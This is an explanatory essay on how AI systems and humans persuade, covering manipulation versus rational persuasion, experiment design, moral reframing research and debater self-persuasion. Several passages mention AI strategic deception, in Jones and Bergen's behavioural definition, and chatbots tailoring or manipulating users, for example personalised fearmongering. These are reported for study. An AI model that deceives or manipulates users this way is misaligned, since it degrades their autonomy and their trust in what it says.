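# How persuasive AI systems are compared with humans, and how each persuades

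## Arguing from one's own reasons and arguing from the audience's beliefs

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication that leaves them able to resist. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now persuade people too, sometimes because they have been instructed to and sometimes as a by-product of answering questions. Researchers have begun to compare them with humans in experiments, and the humans are not always more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI models could out-persuade political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade.

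A score of that kind does not show how each side persuades. People usually argue from their own reasons, choosing the ones that convinced them. A resident who wants the high street closed to cars because of the fumes will talk about fumes to both the shopkeeper and the doctor. Arguing from the audience's beliefs means choosing whatever will move a particular listener, given what they already believe and value. The resident would then talk to the shopkeeper about takings and to the doctor about asthma. This takes some knowledge of the listener, or at least good guesses. Psychologists call the underlying ability theory of mind, which means being able to represent what someone else knows, believes and wants, and to use it.

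### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives a widely used set of definitions for influence by AI. It treats influence as the broadest category and divides it by method. Coercion uses incentives nobody could refuse, such as a threat of violence, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that its target can resist, at least in theory.

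One account divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion is likely to convince people because it gives them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is likely to convince them because it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways that tend to degrade their decision-making. Deception, which creates a false belief, is one kind of manipulation, but much manipulation doesn't involve it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Irving manipulates Tonya, without necessarily giving her a false belief, by making it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she does not do as he wishes.

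These definitions depend on the process of persuasion, not its result. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm to a person's autonomy, even if the outcome is good, while rational persuasion does no harm in itself but can still end badly. In their example, a person accepts, for good reasons, advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. So a persuader can lead someone to a false belief by rational means or to a true one by manipulation. Real conversations also mix the two. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

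Other writers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes awareness, saying that manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion leaves them authentically endorsing what they now believe. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) say that a rationally persuaded person understands how and why their view changed, while a manipulated person looks back and feels "played". According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account in philosophy is Noggle's from 1996, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is a mistake. The paper rejects his account, but judging persuaders by their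 own standards is useful for the cases below.

Definitions also differ on whether intent matters. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they leave intent out on purpose. One of their cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want the model to convince him of this. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, include "deliberately" in their definition of manipulation and require rational persuasion to have transparent goals. To interpret experiments, it is enough to say that rational persuasion changes a mind by giving reasons that the listener can inspect and reject, while manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning.

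Even the plain wording leaves a grey area. Jones and Bergen name the most important example, the selective use of facts to support a case. Everything the persuader states is true and the listener can check it, but someone chose those facts for their effect. Arguing from the audience's beliefs often takes this form.

### How experiments measure a persuasive effect

In a typical experiment, a human or AI persuader talks with a persuadee, who rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues took such ratings for chats of at least five exchanges. A change in one group's ratings is weak evidence of persuasion on its own, because some people reconsider merely because they are answering the same question twice, others try to please the experimenter, and anyone who starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise.

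Researchers therefore add a control group, which gives the same ratings without meeting the persuader, and assign people to the groups at random. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, so anything else that shifts the ratings affects both alike. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among those who met the persuader and from 40 to 43 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages, 9 percentage points. The other 3 points of the rise would have happened anyway.

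With random assignment, the final ratings alone would give a fair estimate of the effect, but adjusting for people's first ratings makes it more precise. If each group has 500 people and the final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups is about 3.1 points either way, which is large for an effect of 9 points. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment cuts the margin to about 1.9 points.

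How to interpret the number depends on what the control group does. In an active control, participants have a similar conversation on an unrelated topic. They spend as long typing, get the same friendly attention and, in an AI study, have the same novelty of chatting with a machine, so the groups differ in the argument itself. Akbulut and colleagues instead had control participants turn over static information cards. The researchers had selected the cards to favour one side, and had instructed the chatbot to favour it too. Their comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which will normally be less than the whole effect of the conversation. Figures from the two designs are not directly comparable.

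A difference in averages doesn't show how many people changed their minds. A nine-point difference may mean that everyone moved by nine points, or that one person in ten moved by ninety and the rest didn't move. It also doesn't show whether the persuasion was legitimate. Akbulut and colleagues use the term "persuasive efficacy" even in a study of manipulation, because a changed rating may reflect manipulative tactics, legitimate ones, or both. To find out which tactics changed the ratings, researchers have to look at what the persuader said.

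### Starting from what the other person accepts

The phrase *argumentum ad hominem* (argument to the person) now suggests a personal attack, but Hitchcock shows in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that for most of its history it meant arguing from the audience's beliefs. Aristotle had distinguished absolute proof from proof relative to a particular person. Galileo used the Latin phrase for an argument that starts from premises the opponent accepts but the arguer does not, and derives a conclusion the opponent dislikes. John Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* of 1689, described it as pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions".

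The target of such an argument must accept the conclusion, take back the concession, or find a fault in the inference. Hitchcock repeats a nineteenth-century example from Richard Whately's logic textbook, in which critics accuse a sportsman of barbarity for killing harmless hares and trout, and he asks them why they eat meat. Since they eat meat, these critics must explain how killing for food differs from killing for sport, but the sportsman has not shown that hunting is right.

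Locke thought little of arguing from the audience's beliefs. He pointed out that showing another man to be wrong does not make one right, and he held that only proofs drawn from the evidence teach anybody anything. Hitchcock agrees that the method proves little, but he considers it legitimate even when the speaker does not share the premises. In his view, the speaker goes wrong only by claiming to have proved the conclusion to everyone, because the argument binds only those who accepted the premises.

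In the late twentieth century, logicians turned the practice into a rule. Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), modelled argument as a dialogue in which the parties take on commitments and can sometimes withdraw them. One type is the persuasion dialogue, where each side tries to prove its own thesis from the commitments of the other. Walton (1999), in *Dialectical Relevance in Persuasion Dialogue*, reduces it to four requirements:

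- the respondent accepts the premises as commitments;
- each inference in the chain is structurally correct;
- the chain ends in the proponent's thesis;
- only arguments of this kind count towards the proponent's goal.

Walton (1993), *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, distinguishes a person's beliefs from their commitments, which others can infer from what the person has said and done. For example, a man called Smith has often told his wife that family comes before work. When he wants to stay in a business meeting although their daughter is ill at day care, his wife can hold him to what he has said, whatever he privately thinks. Walton calls commitments that nobody has ever stated "dark-side" commitments. A persuader has to guess at these and then test the guess by asking. In a debate, each debater's real aim is to win over a third party, such as an audience or a referee, so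 the most important premises are the ones the third party will grant.

Walton accepts the objection that the listener's commitments may be false, but replies that his model concerns acceptance and that one party can rationally persuade another of something untrue. Because the premises must be ones the listener accepts, a speaker who argues only from their own reasons has not made a proper persuasive argument unless the listener shares those reasons or comes to share them along the way. Fitting the argument to the audience is the normal case in this theory, and the resident who talks to everyone about fumes is the one making the mistake. Yet none of the four requirements concerns what the proponent believes, so someone could satisfy them all without believing their own argument.

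The political philosopher John Rawls did set a condition of that kind. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) considers how citizens with different religions and philosophies can argue about the basic terms of a shared political life. Ideally they reason from premises that they accept and think others could reasonably accept too. Rawls also allows two other forms of discourse. In declaration, people explain how their own religious or secular doctrine leads them to support a fair political order. They do this to reassure others, without expecting them to adopt the doctrine. In conjecture, people argue from what they believe, or guess, to be someone else's doctrine, and try to show that this person can support such an order too. For example, a non-believer might suggest that a believer could regard religious toleration as a limit God sets on human liberty, though the non-believer does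 not assert this.

Conjecture is the purest form of arguing from the audience's beliefs, and Rawls requires it to be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must openly explain their intention and say that they do not hold the premises themselves. People disagree about whether anyone can argue this way without some insincerity. Schwartzman defends conjecture against this objection, and against concerns about cultural imperialism and about an outsider's authority to interpret a faith.

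### Honesty is a separate question

Rawls's condition makes sense only if arguing from another person's premises can be either honest or dishonest. An atheist lawyer who tells a congregation "I don't believe this, but you do, and here is what follows from it" is openly fitting the argument to the audience. Arguing from one's own reasons can also involve lying, as when a campaigner who really cares about fumes doubles the asthma figures to make the case.

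El-Sayed and colleagues reach a similar view when they rank six mechanisms of AI persuasion by how likely each is to harm a person's reasoning. Deception and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering rank highest. Personalisation, which means using facts about the individual listener to tailor the message, ranks lowest. Telling a hurried traveller that the train is faster than the car, and an environmentally minded one that it pollutes less, does not impair either traveller's ability to decide. On this view, some tailoring is even a duty, since an appeal to reason in technical language that the listener cannot follow does not count as rational persuasion. But they warn that personalisation strengthens whatever it is combined with, so a system that knows which users are anxious can target its fearmongering better.

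El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking, the omission of relevant information, under a different mechanism with an intermediate risk, but every argument fitted to its audience also leaves something out, and their scheme does not resolve this tension. The hurried traveller, for example, has heard about the speed but may not have heard about the fare. Whether an omission is acceptable probably depends on what the listener would think on learning of it. People tend to assume that a reason they hear is the speaker's own and that it convinced someone who looked into the matter. A persuader who picks arguments for their effect without saying so benefits from that assumption. This does little harm if the listener would not mind finding out, but a listener who would want to withdraw their agreement has been "played" in Jones and Bergen's sense, even though every statement was true.

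In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman separates two parts of honesty. Expressive sincerity is saying what you think. Discursive integrity is taking responsibility for what you say, and defending or modifying it when others disagree. People who answer every challenge with "it's just my opinion" may be sincere but lack integrity. Chrisman also knows philosophers who will keep giving arguments for a claim indefinitely, leaving him unsure whether they believe it.

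A chatbot resembles those philosophers more than it resembles the campaigner. It can produce reasons on request for almost any position, and Jones and Bergen suggest that it could keep arguing a weak or immoral case under social pressure that would make a person baulk. The question of whether it believes those reasons may have no answer, because scholars disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. Jones and Bergen avoid this question by defining strategic deception through behaviour. A system deceives strategically if it can give true answers when its instructions or rewards favour them, but selectively gives misleading ones when those are favoured instead. The phrase "own reasons" needs similar care when applied to AI. Experimenters can observe whether a system's choice of arguments changes with the listener and whether its statements are true.

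### An illustration in numbers

In this example, which uses invented figures, a speaker wants to convince a listener that closing the high street to cars would leave the town better off. The listener thinks there is a 30% chance that this is right. There are four true arguments for the claim and one false one, and the speaker and listener give them different weights.

| Argument | Weight for the speaker | Weight for the listener |
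|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| A safer walk to school | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| More trade for the shops | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Buses that run on time | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The government will pay for everything (false) | none | 0.9 |

The weights are in log-odds, a scale on which the effects of separate arguments add up. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so 50% is 0 and the listener's 30% is −0.85. An argument's weight is the amount it adds, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the listener thinks the stated fact would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A weight of 0.8 multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A total *L* converts back to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−*L*).

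Suppose each speaker has time for two arguments. A speaker who argues from their own reasons picks clean air and the walk to school, which are worth 0.3 to this listener. The total is −0.85 + 0.3 = −0.55, or about 37%. A speaker who knows the listener picks shops and buses, which are worth 1.4 and bring the total to 0.55, or about 63%. A speaker willing to lie pairs shops with the false promise of government money. Those are worth 1.7 and bring the total to 0.85, or about 70%. Most of the gain comes from choosing better among true arguments, and the lie adds only about seven points.

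The gap is so wide because the invented weights run in nearly opposite directions for the two people. The speaker's favourite pair is the worst of the six possible true pairs for this listener, and picking two of the four at random would give about 50% on average. If the listener shared the speaker's priorities, arguing from one's own reasons and fitting the argument to the audience would produce the same speech. Speakers who argue from their own reasons therefore lose more persuasiveness the more their values differ from the listener's. The loss is probably largest across a political or moral divide, where experiments on moral reframing find that people still tend to argue from their own values.

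On Noggle's account, how we judge the fitted pair depends on what the speaker thinks of the listener's 0.8, even though the words could be the same either way. If the speaker thinks the listener simply cares more about trade, the 0.8 is a legitimate difference in values and the speaker isn't tricking anyone. If the speaker thinks the 0.8 is wrong, perhaps because the extra trade would be tiny, and appeals to it anyway, the speaker is trying to get the listener to make what the speaker regards as a mistake.

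Without the limit of two arguments, a speaker can recite all four true ones, which adds 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.7 and reaches about 70%, as far as the liar got. This speaker has told no lies and knows nothing about the listener. Some of the arguments have little effect, but the speaker does not need to know which. The example shows three strategies: giving one's own reasons, fitting the reasons to the audience, and relying on the number of arguments.

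Volume looks this good only on two assumptions. The first is that the arguments are independent. If the listener cares about punctual buses mainly because they bring customers to the shops, the bus argument may add only 0.2 once the shops have come up, and the fitted pair then reaches 54% instead of 63%. Many versions of the same point therefore add little to the first. The second assumption is that the listener's attention does not run out. If each argument counts for half as much as the one before it, and the speaker makes the four true ones in the order of the table, starting with their own favourites, the listener ends at 42%. The fitted pair, with the shops first, still reaches 56% under the same rule. Knowing the listener therefore matters more than having many arguments when attention is scarce, and less when it is plentiful.

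The sum also leaves out the objections that listeners raise, aloud or silently, which psychologists call counterarguing. A weak argument can provoke an objection that reduces the listener's agreement by more than the argument increased it. A listener who suspects that the speaker searched for whatever would work also has good reason to give every argument less weight.

Giving one's own reasons takes no preparation, but tailoring them to a listener requires theory of mind or information about that listener. Persuading by volume requires many separate, relevant points and a listener willing to hear them out, and few people have that many points on more than a handful of subjects. Jones and Bergen note that language models have generally been exposed to a much wider range of facts and viewpoints than any individual, including little-known facts that address particular doubts. That gives them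 an obvious way to persuade by volume, and in the large chatbot experiments that Akbulut and colleagues review, factual richness mattered more than personalisation.

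## Moral reframing: experiments on arguing from the other side's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's moral values, whether or not the speaker shares them. Most experiments on it concern American politics and build on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity covers religious reverence and disgust at contamination. In surveys, American liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, and loyalty, authority and purity less strongly.

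In an early test, *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer found that American opinion pieces and public-service announcements about the environment relied mostly on concerns about harm and care. When they instead wrote a message about purity, stressing how dirty and disgusting pollution is, the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared. In 2015 the same researchers published *From Gulf to Bridge*, six studies that extended the idea to other issues and to liberal audiences.

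### What people write to the other side

Feinberg and Willer recruited 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage and asked them to write four or five sentences to convince conservatives who opposed it. In a companion study, 84 conservatives wrote arguments to convince liberals that English should be the official language of the United States. The researchers told both groups that they would test the arguments on real opponents and enter successful writers in a draw for $50. Assistants who did not know the hypotheses then recorded which side's values each argument appealed to or attacked. An argument could fall into more than one of these categories.

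| What the argument did | Liberals writing to conservatives | Conservatives writing to liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed to the writer's own side's values | 74% | 70% |
| Appealed to the target's values | 9% | 8% |
| Attacked the target's values | 34% | 14% |

Thirty-two liberals attacked conservative values, for instance by telling religious readers that their faith should have no part in the law, and eight appealed to those values. Twelve conservatives attacked liberal values and seven appealed to them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

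The issues probably explain some of this. Whatever the audience, the obvious argument for same-sex marriage is equal rights, and for a common language it is national unity. Nobody wrote to their own side for comparison, so a small adjustment to the audience could have gone undetected. Even so, fewer than one writer in ten appealed to the opponent's values, although the opponent was clearly described and money was at stake.

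### How far reframed arguments moved people

In the other four studies, participants read a short article and then rated their agreement with several statements.

- **Health care (258 people).** One article called health coverage a basic human right. The other warned that a lack of insurance means more unclean, infected and diseased Americans.
- **Military spending (306 people).** One article presented the armed forces as a way for disadvantaged people to reach equal standing, and the other as a source of national unity and greatness.
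- **Same-sex marriage (261 people).** One article argued from equal treatment and another described same-sex couples as patriotic Americans. A third group read about the history of skiing.
- **Official English (278 people).** One article argued that the policy would protect immigrants from discrimination. The comparison group read about the history of neckties.

The table converts the results from five-point scales to a 0–100 scale.

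| Position | Readers | Comparison | Difference in support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | Conservatives | Purity v. fairness | 9.5 | 1 to 18 |
| Universal health care | Conservatives | Purity v. fairness | 6.5 | −0.5 to 13.5 |
| Military spending | Liberals | Fairness v. loyalty and authority | 13 | 4.5 to 21.5 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty v. fairness | 14.5 | 4.5 to 24.5 |
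| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty v. skiing | 13 | 0.5 to 25.5 |
| Official English | Liberals | Fairness v. neckties | 10.5 | 2 to 19 |

These are large differences for one short article, but the intervals are wide and several barely exclude zero. Only the comparisons with skiing and neckties measure a persuasive effect against a control group. In the others, the reframed article could have done better only because the usual one annoyed its readers. The marriage study offers some evidence against that, because conservatives who read the usual equal-treatment article held about the same views afterward as the skiing group, so the article seems not to have moved them in either direction.

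The figures for "conservatives" are estimates for someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, and the samples leaned left. That person scores about 4.7 in the health-care study and 4.9 in the marriage study, on a seven-point scale where 4 is moderate. The results therefore describe people slightly right of centre better than committed conservatives. Feinberg and Willer also acknowledge that they did not test whether the effects lasted or held up against counterarguments.

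Researchers who knew the theory wrote all these articles. Feinberg and Willer also tested arguments written by their own participants. The conservatives' few reframed arguments for official English moved liberals more than their ordinary ones did, but the liberals' reframed arguments for same-sex marriage did no better with conservatives than their ordinary ones. One group wrote only seven reframed arguments and the other only eight, so these results may reflect the skill of a few writers.

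### Why people rarely do it

One proposed reason is that people do not see the other side's values. Feinberg and Willer's later review, *Moral reframing* (2019), cites research in which people experience their moral convictions as objective truths, which makes it hard to recognise that someone else has different ones. People may also think an argument from values they don't share is weak because it doesn't persuade them. The other main proposal is that people see they could appeal to the other side's values but choose not to. They may feel that doing so is unethical, fear what their allies will think, or worry about strengthening values they oppose.

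To separate these, Feinberg and Willer showed 171 liberals and 105 conservatives a reframed article and an ordinary one and asked which would better persuade the other side. Among the liberals, 64% chose the reframed article, and 80% of those said they would send it. Among the conservatives, 85% chose it, and 94% of those said they would send it. So about half of all the liberals and four-fifths of all the conservatives picked the reframed article and were willing to use it, far more than the 8 or 9% who had written a reframed argument. Guessing would give 50%, however, so the liberals' 64% is weak evidence that they recognised the better argument.

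Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, looked more closely at why people refuse to reframe. They asked 249 American liberals to imagine running an environmental workshop for local conservatives and to choose an opening message, and 73% chose the version in conservative language. Participants were more likely to choose it if they gave effectiveness as their reason, and less likely if they wanted to be true to their own beliefs. One who turned it down admitted that it might work better in some communities but found it "too disingenuous". Even those who chose it felt slightly less comfortable and sincere about it than they expected to feel about the liberal version.

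So some people do resist using reframed arguments, but this seems to explain only a minority of cases. Most people will use a reframed argument if someone gives them one, but find it harder to think of one and write it themselves.

That suggests teaching might help. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025), in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, tested Perspectives, an online course of five to eight half-hour modules that includes a lesson on moral foundations. Students took a six-question quiz in which they picked the most effective moral argument to use with a liberal or a conservative. Those who had finished the course got 61% of the answers right, while those still waiting to take it got 49%, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. In a second study, which had no control group, 300 students improved from an average of 3.4 correct answers to 4.1 over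 a semester.

The correct answers on the quiz came from the theory in the lesson, so a higher score shows that students had learned which values the course assigns to each side. The researchers did not check whether the arguments students picked would persuade anyone. Selterman and colleagues note that students might have done differently if they had to write their own arguments. The first result is also less certain because the researchers assigned whole classes to take the course or wait but analysed the students as if each had been assigned separately, and because fewer than half of the original 775 students remained in the final comparison.

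### Asking voters what they value

A persuader who can ask questions can learn a stranger's values instead of guessing them from their politics. Kalla, Levine and Broockman (2022), in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, tested this approach with 1,034 voters and 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which campaigns for abortion rights. The canvassers listened for the moral values each voter expressed and fitted their appeal to them. For example, a canvasser might tell a voter who cared about fairness that it is only fair to support women in their decisions. According to KFF Health News, Planned Parenthood's canvassers in Maine worked the voter's values into a personal story about abortion.

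The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and some evidence that they changed policy views. An earlier experiment with long doorstep conversations had found no effect on abortion attitudes, so Kalla and colleagues had reason to think that the moral fit helped. But the two campaigns also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much the moral fit contributed.

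Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, more directly compared guessing people's values with knowing them. In three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages fitted to each person's actual top value modestly increased concern, support for climate policy and other outcomes across the political spectrum. Messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives. A persuader who gives every conservative a purity argument will often assume the wrong value.

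### Replications and failures

Since 2015 the record has been mixed. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) found that videos about loyalty to America and personal liberty reduced conservatives' anti-mask beliefs for at least a week. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg, 2018) found that conservatives' support for Donald Trump fell more when a message accused him of dodging the draft than when it accused him of prejudice. The paper's second study was less clear, because the test of whether liberals and conservatives responded differently fell short of statistical significance on all three outcomes.

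The research began with environmental messages, and these have been retested the most. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) partly replicated the 2013 result with 699 Turkish speakers. *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 715 Americans, found no gain in policy support from matching a message to the reader's moral foundations, though readers rated mismatched messages as less effective. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, tried to replicate a 2016 study by Wolsko and colleagues, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. Framing messages in conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in either of their two studies.

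The largest test is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Purity framing raised concern about climate change the most, by about 2.5 points. But the messages worked much the same on both parties. Only 12 of 90 tests for party differences were significant, when chance alone would produce four or five. The theory predicts that purity framing should mainly move conservatives, though a message that moves everybody slightly is still useful to a campaigner.

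None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes. However, The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that in a different test, of 17 interventions, a message about the "purity and sanctity" of the land moved Republicans to financial action such as donating. So it is still unclear whether reframing can change costly behaviour. It is more realistic to expect a short climate message to shift attitudes by a few points than by the double-digit differences of 2015. Those differences concerned other issues, and small studies with significant results tend to overstate effects.

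### Does reframing work because the values match?

Feinberg and Willer argue that reframing works because the argument matches the listener's moral convictions, which makes it hard to dismiss. Two results from 2015 support this explanation. Conservatives said the patriotic case for same-sex marriage resonated with their values more than the equal-treatment case did, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the patriotic case's effect. In the study on making English the official language, the fairness article raised support by 12 points among people who put unusual weight on fairness and had no detectable effect on people who put little weight on it.

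*The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of lecture notes by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, challenges the theory behind moral reframing. Researchers measure moral foundations with a questionnaire, but comparing two groups' average scores makes sense only if the questions work the same way in both groups, and attempts to show this have mostly failed. The notes also object that, even if the survey results are taken at face value, conservatives value purity more than liberals do but do not clearly value it more than care or fairness. An argument from care should then match conservatives' convictions about as well as an argument from purity, so it is unclear why switching to purity would help.

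Feinberg and Willer had anticipated the second objection in 2015. They replied that the questionnaire can compare different people on one foundation but cannot rank the foundations within one person. They also argued that conservative positions on issues such as tax and war suggest that other values often override fairness. Finally, they said that if conservatives weighed all five foundations equally, any moral argument should have persuaded them, which did not happen. This last reply is circular because it uses the success of reframing as evidence for the theory meant to explain that success. The evidence on resonance has a similar weakness, since people may say an article fits their values because it has just persuaded them.

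A better reply is to drop the claim about political groups and argue only that messages persuade better when they match the individual listener. Reinero and colleagues found a modest benefit from fitting messages to individuals, even though most people on both sides had the same top value. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 700 studies also found that messages persuade better when they match the listener's motives, moral or otherwise. The average correlation was 0.20, but results varied widely, and the advantage was largest over messages that conflicted with the listener's motives. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding arguments that put the listener off.

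Another possibility is that the values signal group membership. Wolsko and colleagues found that patriotic environmental appeals persuaded conservatives largely because conservatives assumed the speaker was one of them. Voelkel and Brandt, in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, found that people's endorsement of a moral value depends on which group it would benefit. On this view, loyalty language helps because conservatives take it as a sign that their own side would gain, even if their moral outlook isn't deeply different from that of liberals.

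The simplest alternative explanation is that a reframed argument is new to the listener. A conservative who opposes same-sex marriage has heard the equal-rights case many times, and their view already takes it into account. In the log-odds example of the high street, a familiar argument would add nothing to the listener's starting point, while a new one could add its full weight. The listener is also less likely to have an objection ready for a new argument.

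Feinberg and Willer tested whether novelty explained the effect in the military study by asking readers how original the article was. Originality accounted for some of the effect on its own, but it stopped mattering once they included a measure of whether readers saw the military as promoting fairness. They concluded that the article was persuasive because it matched liberal values. But the fairness measure was based on whether readers thought the military helps to reduce inequality, which the article had just argued. People who accepted the article's main claim became more favourable to its conclusion, as would happen with any good new argument. Stronger evidence against novelty is that the fairness article did not move conservatives, though it was presumably new to them too. However, many of them may already have supported military spending. Settling the question would require an experiment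 that separately varies whether an argument is new and whether it appeals to the listener's values.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments on surveillance and hiring technology, which found that arguments with no moral content can also persuade people with moral convictions. Moral arguments persuaded too, but they made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, which may make compromise harder. In a 77,000-person study of chatbots, AI prompted to use moral reframing was less persuasive than AI prompted to give facts. Both results suggest that giving good reasons matters more than using the right moral vocabulary.

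The explanation also affects whether reframing counts as rational persuasion. Someone who tells a liberal that the army helps poor recruits get ahead has given a reason the liberal can check. The health-care article about diseased neighbours is more doubtful. Infection is relevant, but the researchers chose words such as "unclean" and "disgusting" to trigger a moral reaction, and they suggested in 2015 that moral arguments may escape close scrutiny because they work on intuition. To the extent that reframing works by escaping scrutiny, it is closer to manipulation.

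### Speakers who do not share the value

There is only indirect evidence on whether listeners punish a speaker who borrows their values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla discuss an experiment about Scott Miller, a fictional Democratic presidential candidate with progressive economic policies. Conservatives and moderates supported him more when he defended those policies by appealing to patriotism and respect for tradition, even though he was a Democrat. But participants also read that Miller's own principles were patriotic and traditional, so he appeared to mean what he said.

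Feinberg and Willer expect reframing to fail when the audience despises the speaker, such as when the conservative broadcaster Sean Hannity tells liberals that the military helps the poor. They base this on general research into party loyalty, and disliking Hannity is different from doubting his sincerity. A University of Delaware dissertation, *Putting morality to work*, found that reframed health messages could provoke anger and counterarguing among conservative Christians, but it did not trace this to suspicion of the speaker.

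Audiences seem likely to penalize obvious insincerity, especially if reframing works partly by making the speaker appear to be on their side. It is less clear how they would respond to a speaker who follows Rawls's condition and admits to not holding the value. Such a speaker makes the same argument without appearing to share the value, so an experiment that varied only the admission would show how much of the effect depends on letting the audience assume a shared belief.

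## Debating competitions and what debate does to speakers and listeners

Competitive debaters often argue for positions they don't hold. People don't consider this dishonest because they know the organisers assign sides at random. Random assignment also makes a tournament a natural experiment on how arguing for a position affects the speaker.

### How far debaters move towards their side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. They use "self-persuasion" to mean a shift in someone's own view towards a position they have to argue. The debaters learned their motion and side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and answered a survey just before they began to speak. They answered another after the hour-long debate,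 before the adjudicators announced the result.

In the surveys, debaters estimated how likely it was that a factual statement favouring one side was true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win at least half of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. Finally, they divided as much as €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work favoured one side of the motion.

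The researchers paid for accurate answers to the first two questions, under a rule that gave honest answers the best chance of winning a prize. Someone who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true wins 79% of the time by answering 70% and 75% of the time by answering 90%. A debater who exaggerated to look loyal to the team would therefore earn less on average.

Before the tournament, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. The table shows how far apart their beliefs were afterwards, with 95% margins of error.

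| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0–100 scale) | 7.2 ± 2.1 | 5.1 ± 2.5 |
| Confidence in the case (0–100 scale) | 5.9 ± 1.9 | 7.9 ± 2.5 |
| Charity donation (nine-step scale) | 0.10 ± 0.19 | 0.20 ± 0.19 |

Fifteen minutes of preparation separated the two sides' beliefs about facts but had no detectable effect on their donations. Judging by the answers of adjudicators, who had no side to defend, the two groups moved about equally far in opposite directions, so a typical debater's factual beliefs shifted by three or four points, half the gap between the two sides. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their effects average about a fifth of those in earlier laboratory studies. The laboratory effects may be larger because researchers chose especially divisive cases or because journals favoured striking results.

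The debate did not clearly bring the two sides' views closer together. At the online tournaments, where debaters answered the confidence question both times, the gap in factual beliefs narrowed by about two points and the gap in confidence widened by about one. Both changes are within the margin of error. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so it could easily have missed a smaller convergence. A day later, after at least one unrelated debate, the gap in factual beliefs at the online tournaments was still 80% of its size at the end of the debate.

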